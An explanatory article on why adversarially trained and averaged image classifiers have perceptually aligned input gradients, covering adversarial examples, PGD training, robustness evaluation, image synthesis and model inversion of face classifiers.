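# Perceptually aligned gradients: why adversarial training and averaging over models make image classifiers' features recognisable to people

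## Input gradients, adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". The input gradient records how fast the classifier's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and it can be displayed as a picture. For a photograph of a dog, the input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like television static. If the network is instead trained on images altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training, the input gradient for the same photograph shows the dog's edges and outline. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported this contrast, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows it for one network design, ResNet-50, trained both ways on the same photographs.

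Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned when people can recognise in them features that matter for the class. Adversarial training can produce such gradients even though it does not reward readable gradients and no person looks at them during training. Averaging gradients over many ordinary classifiers, or over many noisy copies of one picture, also often produces recognisable shapes, without any adversarial attacks.

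Most of the experiments use four public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour pictures 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and the competition set usually used has 1.2 million of them in 1,000 classes.

### What an input gradient measures

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained the idea by way of a linear classifier. If the score for class $c$ were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

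$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$, arranged as an image, is the input gradient. An entry with a large absolute value marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot, and the entry's sign shows whether increasing the pixel's value raises or lowers the score. One backward pass through the network (the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights) computes every entry at once.

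Work on robustness more often differentiates the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The two gradients are close relatives. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the loss gradient for an image of class $y$ in terms of the class scores $z_i$ and the probabilities $p_i$:

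$$\nabla_x L = \Big(\sum_{i} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i\Big) - \nabla_x z_y$$

So the loss gradient is a blend of the gradients of all the class scores. The sum runs over every class, the correct one included, so the correct class ends up with the negative coefficient $p_y - 1$, and each rival enters in proportion to the probability the network gives it. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, every coefficient is close to zero and the loss gradient nearly vanishes. (This turns out to cause trouble for people trying to measure robustness.)

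An input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, so it does not directly show what would happen if the dog's ears disappeared. Its appearance also depends a little on how it is drawn. For their colour images, Tsipras and colleagues cut off values beyond three standard deviations and rescaled the rest to a displayable range, with no other processing. Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign and kept only the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels.

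### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

The static in an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like an absence of information, but it is a working set of directions for changing the classifier's answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a change too small to notice that makes a network give a wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that a single step along the signs of the input gradient is often enough to produce one:

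$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\epsilon$ is the step size. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, this step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can fool modern networks because the networks behave linearly enough for many small effects to add up. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the score by $\epsilon m n$. When the inputs are pixels, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the score grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small.

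An adversarial example made to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training images, so the causes of this vulnerability are partly shared between networks.

An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is an image $x+\delta$ that the network assigns to some class other than $y$, with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes.

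The customary bound for small images is 8/255 in L-infinity, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes as the most common case for CIFAR. Image files usually record each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted 8/255 for its public comparison of models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also adopted an L2 bound of 0.5 for the CIFAR sets.

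L2 distances are harder to picture. An L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the usual L2 bound. Robustness figures under different norms or bounds are therefore not comparable, and training against one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against another.

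All these bounds are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Croce and colleagues treat robustness within them as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours.

### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

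$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For the inner maximum, an attacker looks for the permitted change to an image that most increases the current network's loss. The trainer then solves the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result depends on how well it is approximated. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a single gradient step, which cut an MNIST network's error rate on single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger bounds a network can overfit to single-step attacks and still have no defence against attacks that take several steps. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. With a bound of 8 levels out of 255, one round of their training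 on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one to a random point within the bound.
2. With the weights fixed, compute the input gradient of the loss at that point. Raise each pixel value by 2 levels where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2 where it is negative.
3. Project back. If a value now lies more than 8 levels from its original, return it to the 8-level limit.
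4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until there have been seven of each. (Seven steps of 2 could carry a value 14 levels away, which is why the projection matters.)
5. Treat the resulting images as ordinary training data with their original labels, and change the weights by one step of gradient descent to lower the loss on them.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

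where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the return to within the bound. The next batch then meets slightly different weights and a fresh attack, at the price of several times the computation of ordinary training.

Without the random start, a network could memorise the training images and learn gradients that mislead the attack at exactly those points, as Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *Strength in Numbers*. The weight update in step 5 has a looser justification in Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. For smooth functions, the theorem guarantees that updating the weights to reduce the loss at the worst-case perturbation also reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth, and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily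 during training.

They also had some evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. When they started it from 100,000 random points around an image, it reached many different endpoints with almost the same loss and no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

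### Measuring robustness

That 45.8% is a robust accuracy, which in principle means the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the bound. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The published number is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack could lower.

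How far a model's measured robustness falls under a stronger attack depends on how good the first attack was. Croce and Hein identify two weaknesses in plain PGD. The user has to choose its step size, and it follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks when a network is very confident. They demonstrated the second problem on a published CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD made no progress. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any classification, and the model then proved much less robust.

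Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that does not shrink when the model's output scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. In the standard procedure, each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the reported robust accuracy of nearly all of them, in 13 cases by over ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

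The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for perturbations of up to 8/255 listed an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy. The entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, less than two percentage points below their 2017 figure, so their conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well for that kind of model.

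Other entries have proved less robust than first measured. One model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when evaluators attacked the model it was built on and reused the perturbations. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that make random choices as they run, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for one such classifier, which is higher than 73.71% but was measured with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random passes.

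Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack towards nearby adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

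They also listed signs of gradient masking. One is that a single-step attack beats a many-step one, and another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A third is that an attack still fails when the bound is removed, since an attacker free to change the whole image should always win. A model with readable gradients can still have this problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the robust accuracy of a model with perceptually aligned gradients from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11%.

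A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search, from these starting points, found no adversarial example. Establishing robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the bound causes a misclassification.

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that this answer cannot be changed by any perturbation whose L2 norm is less than $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

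An ensemble averages over networks instead of over noise. It consists of $k$ networks with separate weights, often trained the same way from different random starting weights, and its prediction is the mean of theirs, $p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p(y\mid x,\theta_i)$. The derivative of a mean is the mean of the derivatives, so the input gradient of the ensemble's probability for a class is the mean of its members' input gradients.

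## What the gradients of robust models look like and how alignment is measured

Readable input gradients turned up as a side effect of other work. Tsipras and colleagues were studying why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and they plotted loss gradients to find out which pixels each kind of network relied on. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that merges some of its classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". On all three, adversarial training turned static into recognisable edges and outlines. (Ross and Doshi-Velez had already found something similar for digits and characters, in networks whose training penalised large input gradients.)

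Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradients further by running PGD from a test image to raise the loss, usually with a bound far larger than the training bound. On Restricted ImageNet, for example, they trained with an L2 bound of 1 and attacked with a bound of 40. The result was a noisy copy of the photograph for ordinary networks, but often looked like a picture of some other class for adversarially trained ones. Blending that picture with the original produced plausible in-between images.

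Their brief explanation was that people do not notice changes within the training bound, so a network that learns to ignore those changes should depend on features closer to the ones people use. They also took the pictures as a sign that these networks did not owe their robustness to gradient masking, because following the gradient did eventually lead to other classes. That is reasonable evidence for networks trained with PGD but not a general test, since Zhang and colleagues later broke a defence whose gradients were also readable.

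### Generating images by raising a class score

If following a gradient can turn a photograph into another class by accident, it should also be possible to do it on purpose. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used one adversarially trained ResNet-50 per data set as an image generator. For a chosen class $y$, they looked for

$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

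On ImageNet the procedure ran as follows.

1. Compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values in the training photographs of class $y$, at a quarter of full resolution.
2. Draw a random image from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and enlarge it to 224 pixels square. This seed shares the class's average colours and pixel correlations, and a different seed gives a different final picture.
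3. Compute the input gradient of the loss for class $y$, and take a step of size 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the image is now more than an L2 distance of 40 from the seed, project it back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 60 steps.

The classifier itself was trained with an L2 bound of only 3. Nothing in the procedure describes what a natural image looks like, whereas earlier attempts with ordinary classifiers needed an extra term or a second network to do so.

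Santurkar and colleagues scored their generated images in two ways. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. On ImageNet their images scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of a network's activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. Their ImageNet images scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

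They had a sensible explanation for the disagreement. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, made to raise one classifier's confidence, and adversarial examples often carry over to other classifiers. The Inception Score rewards a classifier's confidence, so it will overrate them. BigGAN is trained to make images indistinguishable from real ones, which is closer to what the second measure tests. Their high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look realistic. It is still striking that they are recognisable at all, given that the ImageNet classifier used to make them was only 45% accurate.

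The same loop, with small changes, filled in missing patches, turned sketches into photograph-like images and enlarged small pictures. Some gains were slight. On Restricted ImageNet, enlarged images matched the originals with a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for standard interpolation. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, a stronger generator that makes images by removing noise step by step. This gave better pictures than using an ordinary classifier's gradients.

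### Recovering an image from its representation

A class score depends on the image only through the network's last hidden layer. For each image $x$ this layer holds a list of numbers $R(x)$, the representation, and the network computes its class scores as weighted sums of them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked how much of an image can be recovered from these numbers. They took a source image $x_1$ and an unrelated target image $x_2$, and changed the source by gradient descent until its representation matched the target's:

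$$\min_{x'}\; \|R(x') - R(x_2)\|_2, \qquad \text{starting from } x' = x_1$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the two representations became nearly identical while the altered image still looked like the source, so pictures of different things can have almost the same representation. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image came to resemble the target, regardless of the source image. This happened even when the target's class was absent from the training data.

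Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this effect was limited to small perturbations like those used in training by restricting how far the source image could be changed. The ordinary network's representation of the source could still get close to that of the target within a small limit, but the robust network's could not until the limit was much larger than the training bound. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside the region it covered.

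They also altered images to increase single components of $R(x)$, starting from noise or randomly chosen photographs. In the robust network, increasing a given component produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes, from every starting image, and the test photographs that activated that component most also showed the feature. In the ordinary network, the results looked meaningless. However, the robust network was less accurate, scoring 92.39% against the ordinary network's 98.01% on Restricted ImageNet, and 57.90% against 76.13% on the full ImageNet.

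### How general the effect is

All of these results came from adversarial training, which left open whether they had to do with robustness in general or with that one method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image experiments with randomised smoothing, the method that averages a network's output over noisy copies of an image. They could not compute the gradient of that average exactly, so they estimated it at each step from 20 noisy copies:

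$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x\, z_t(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $z_t$ is the score of the target class. Following this direction for an ImageNet network with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave images that resembled the target class, though they often lacked overall coherence. A generated "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. The noise level mattered. At $\sigma = 1$ the procedure tended to draw a single instance of the object, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered bits of the object across the picture.

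So adversarial training is not necessary for perceptually aligned gradients. But the experiment does not show that averaging alone is enough, because Kaur and colleagues had also trained the underlying network on noisy images. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) also reports such gradients in networks that label every pixel rather than giving one label per picture.

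In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) report that a network needs little robustness for its gradients to become readable. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity bounds from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked each version with ten steps of PGD.

| Training bound | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
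|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Judged by eye, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks matched the photographs well, including those of the network trained at 1/255. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran a large attack with a bound of 32/255, it turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer on these networks but only added noise on the ordinary one. The network trained at 1/255 is hardly robust by the usual standard of 8/255, but it is far more robust than the ordinary network at 4/255. The result therefore shows that readable gradients need only a little robustness, not that they can appear without any.

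Networks trained against weak attacks also did better on a different dataset than those trained against stronger ones. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographed house numbers and tested them on MNIST's handwritten digits. The ordinary network got 53.98% right. Adversarial training with a bound of 4/255 raised this to 77.26%, while a bound of 8/255 gave 69.25%. Adding a small amount of random noise to the training images, with no attack, did nearly as well as the smallest adversarial bound (74.65% against 75.99%).

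### Faces recovered from robust classifiers

If people can use a robust classifier's gradients to generate a recognisable picture of a dog, they might be able to use the gradients of a classifier trained on photographs of private individuals to generate those individuals' faces. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with full access to such a classifier tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran these attacks on 52 classifiers of celebrity faces, one for each combination of 13 training methods, two network designs and two collections of photographs. Nine of the training methods were published privacy defences or variants of them. The other four were an undefended baseline, adversarial training at two strengths, and a method that blends pairs of training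 images.

The attack starts from a face made by an image generator trained on other people's faces. It uses the classifier's input gradient to adjust the generator's settings until the classifier assigns the face to the targeted person. Leakage is the share of the resulting faces that a separate classifier, the evaluator, matches to that person. Smith and colleagues strengthened the standard attack by changing its loss and multiplying its learning rate by ten. They also scored the same faces with two evaluators, one ordinary and one adversarially trained.

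Smith and colleagues displayed the gradients from the attack for two people, at an early and a late stage, in one network design. In general, the more robust the classifier, the more recognisable the structure. The adversarially trained classifiers' gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. They made this comparison by eye, but Smith and colleagues also calculated the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the nearest direction in which the generator can change its face. A value near 1 means almost all of the gradient points towards some other possible face. Some results for one design and one collection, under the standard attack, are below. The bounds are tiny, since 0.0025 is less than one of an image file's 255 brightness steps.

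| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | Alignment with generator | Leakage, ordinary evaluator | Leakage, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4% | 85.3% | 0.144 | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.01 | 89.1% | 92.0% | 0.420 | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial, bound 0.031 | 84.8% | 87.7% | 0.393 | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| NegLS (privacy defence) | 6.8% | 78.4% | 0.216 | 10.5% | 6.9% |
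| Trap-MID (privacy defence) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.011 | 40.1% | 23.2% |
| AT-AT (made non-robust on purpose) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.021 | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The alignment column broadly matches the pictures. The adversarially trained classifiers score highest, and those with no robustness even at 0.0005 score lowest. Neither the pictures nor the score predicts leakage well. NegLS seemed to protect privacy although its gradients visibly traced facial features, but the stronger attack raised its leakage under the ordinary evaluator from 10.5% to 69.2%. Trap-MID's gradients looked sparse and much less like a face, yet the stronger attack raised its leakage to 87.3%.

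Robustness was a better predictor than the alignment score. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 of the classifiers, using ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy at three tiny bounds, and applied it to 32 others. Its pseudo-R² on those 32 (a measure of fit where 1 is perfect) was 0.740 with the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, and 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator. A formula based on the alignment score had a pseudo-R² of only 0.085.

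These results suggest that a classifier which resists adversarial examples tends to leak more about the people it was trained on. Conversely, the AT-AT classifier leaked little and kept 94.1% ordinary accuracy, but a perturbation of 0.00001 cut its accuracy to 11.9%. The measured effect of adversarial training on leakage depends heavily on which evaluator is used. The ordinary evaluator recognised fewer faces from the adversarially trained classifiers than from the undefended one, while the robust evaluator recognised about twice as many. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the truth. They also report how far the reconstructions are from the real photographs according to a face-recognition network, where smaller is closer. The results are mixed, with distances of 0.806 for the undefended classifier and 0.758 and 0.849 for the two adversarially trained ones.

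### Three phenomena with one name

Researchers have used "perceptually aligned gradients" for at least three different things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated them before deciding to use the term for all three:

- The gradient at a photograph highlights the parts that matter for the class and ignores the rest.
- Following the gradient for many steps generates an image of a chosen class. Kaur and colleagues used the term in this sense.
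- SmoothGrad pictures, which average an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of one image, look sharper than a single gradient.

Highlighting and generation are related, but a network could do well at the first and badly at the second. Highlighting uses one gradient at one real photograph, while generation uses dozens of gradients in a row, mostly at images unlike anything in the training data. SmoothGrad does not change the network. As with an ensemble, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so a SmoothGrad picture of an ordinary classifier $f$ estimates the plain input gradient of a different classifier, the smoothed version of $f$. The sharper picture is therefore evidence about the smoothed classifier, and it can mislead anyone who wants to know what $f$ responds to at that exact image.

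The usual way to judge any of the three is to look. Most of these studies print a grid of pictures and leave the verdict to the reader. Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues at least chose many of their examples at random, which rules out picking the best ones. But a grid cannot show whether one robust network's gradients are more readable than another's, and the impression depends partly on how the pictures are scaled for display. (Controlled tests with human viewers do exist for perturbations averaged over many models.)

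Different phenomena call for different numerical measures. Generated images are scored with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, which have the weaknesses already described. Object localisation tests highlighting indirectly, by requiring a network trained only on class labels to mark where the object is. On photographs of birds, Aggarwal and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. An ordinary network placed 60.37% of boxes correctly, compared with 77.93% for the network with the weakest adversarial training and 69.93% for the one with the strongest. Srinivas and colleagues instead compared a classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model.

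### Alignment with the input image

An earlier measure uses only the gradient and the image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a simple case in which robustness and the gradient's similarity to the image are the same quantity.

Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a linear score $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$, the sum of the pixel values weighted by $z$, with no constant added. Suppose the score is positive. A perturbation $e$ changes the class once $\langle x+e, z\rangle < 0$, which is the same as $-\langle e, z\rangle > \langle x, z\rangle$. The left side can never be larger than $\|e\|\,\|z\|$, and it equals that value when $e$ points directly against $z$. So any successful perturbation must be longer than $\langle x, z\rangle / \|z\|$, and one that is only slightly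 longer will do. Allowing for negative scores as well, the L2 distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

The gradient of $\Psi$ with respect to the image is simply $z$. Writing the gradient in place of $z$ turns this distance into a quantity that anyone can calculate for any differentiable classifier, and Etmann and colleagues named it the alignment:

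$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and its gradient. For an image of a given length, the boundary is furthest away when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image, or of its negative. In this simple case, then, a more robust classifier must have gradients that look more like its inputs.

If the score has a constant term, the alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary. For a score of $\langle x, z\rangle + b$, the distance becomes $|\langle x,z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$ while the alignment stays the same. Suppose $z$ has length 1 and points in the same direction as an image of length 5. The alignment is 5, the highest possible for that image, but with $b = -4$ the score and the distance to the boundary are both only 1.

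Neural networks contain many such constants, known as biases. Without them, a network built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero) has the property that doubling the brightness of an image doubles every class score. For any function of this kind the score equals $\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$, just as in the linear case. With biases, Etmann and colleagues showed that each class score splits into two parts:

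$$\Psi^i(x) = \langle x, \nabla\Psi^i(x)\rangle + \beta^i(x)$$

where $\beta^i(x)$ collects the effect of the biases. The link between alignment and robustness should be strong where the first part dominates and weak where the second does. There is a further gap when a network has more than two classes. The distance to the boundary depends on the difference between the gradients of two class scores, the predicted class and its nearest rival, whereas the picture people look at is usually the gradient of one.

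Researchers tested the link between robustness and alignment by training networks with different penalties on large loss gradients, which made some more robust than others. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of penalties. For each network, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary with three attacks on 1,000 images, and with a formula that treats the class scores as linear around the image. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with distance at first and then levelled off.

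Within a single network, images further from the boundary also had higher alignment on MNIST, but on ImageNet there was no visible relation between the two. So a gradient that closely resembles a particular photograph does not indicate that the network is hard to fool on that photograph. The median of $\langle x, \nabla\Psi\rangle$ before taking the absolute value was also close to zero on ImageNet, which means that about half the gradients pointed slightly away from their images. As robustness increased, these values spread further in both directions. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes ImageNet networks behave more like linear ones, so that the link between robustness and alignment gets stronger as robustness increases. They used only this penalty to make networks robust and did not test adversarial training.

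Even where the link holds, alignment measures how closely a gradient resembles the whole input image, not whether it shows recognisable evidence for the class. A gradient that copied the sofa behind a dog would score well, while one that traced only the dog's ears might score worse, even though it would be more informative to a person.

MNIST gives a clearer example, which Etmann and colleagues raise. The background of a digit has pixel value zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to $\langle x, \nabla\Psi\rangle$. But the blank space where an 8 would have ink is part of the evidence that a digit is a 3. A gradient that marks this space reflects real evidence, yet it lowers the alignment score because it increases $\|\nabla\Psi\|$. The score also changes if the pixel values are shifted so that the background is no longer zero, even if the network is adjusted to give the same predictions.

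Recognisable features can also be the wrong ones. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using an L-infinity bound, and then tried to turn images of zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. This did not produce a plausible horse, and the classifier appeared to have associated "horse" with blue sky.

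## How robust training removes gradient components that lie off the data

Suppose every picture in a collection has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is always 0. Pictures with positive $x_1$ belong to class A, and those with negative $x_1$ belong to class B. A linear classifier computes the score $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and answers A when the score is positive. It labels every picture in the collection correctly because the term $3x_2$ is always 0.

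The input gradient of this classifier is $(1, 3)$ everywhere, so it is largest at $x_2$, the pixel that never varies. Its squared length is $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, and 9 of the 10 come from this off-data component. This also makes the classifier easy to fool. From the picture $(1, 0)$, the decision boundary is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ away, at $(0.9, -0.3)$. Most of that move changes $x_2$ to a value that no picture in the collection has.

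Ordinary training does not fix this. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pixel value it multiplies, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training image, so its weight never moves from its random starting value. Robust training can be modelled by adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient, $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, to the training loss. Shrinking $w_1$ makes the classifier less confident in correct answers, so $w_1$ settles at a compromise between fit and penalty. Shrinking $w_2$ changes no score in the collection, so the penalty reduces $w_2$ to zero. The gradient then lies entirely along $x_1$, so an attacker has to change the pixel that carries the label, and the distance from $(1, 0)$ to the boundary is 1 for any positive $w_1$.

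Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust training does much the same to deep networks. It removes their sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images, and the remaining gradient is recognisable because it points in directions in which natural images vary.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

In 1992, Drucker and Le Cun proposed penalising the input gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried this as a defence against adversarial examples in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on digits and letters to minimise $L + \lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$. When they attacked these networks to make them mistake one digit for another, the altered digits often looked like the target digit.

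Adversarial training has no penalty term, but with a small bound it comes to nearly the same thing. Close to an image $x$, the loss is roughly linear, so $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L$. An attacker with an L2 bound of $\epsilon$ does best by moving the full distance along the gradient, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

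With an L-infinity bound, the best move is the signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components replaces its L2 length. Under either bound, training that minimises the worst-case loss also reduces the size of the gradient.

The score in the two-pixel model is exactly linear, so we can calculate its change under attack without approximation. An attacker with an L2 bound of 0.2 can lower the score of $(1, 0)$ from 1 to $1 - 0.2\sqrt{10} \approx 0.37$. If the weights were $(1, 0)$, the same attacker could lower it only to 0.8. Adversarial training therefore drives the useless weight to zero as well.

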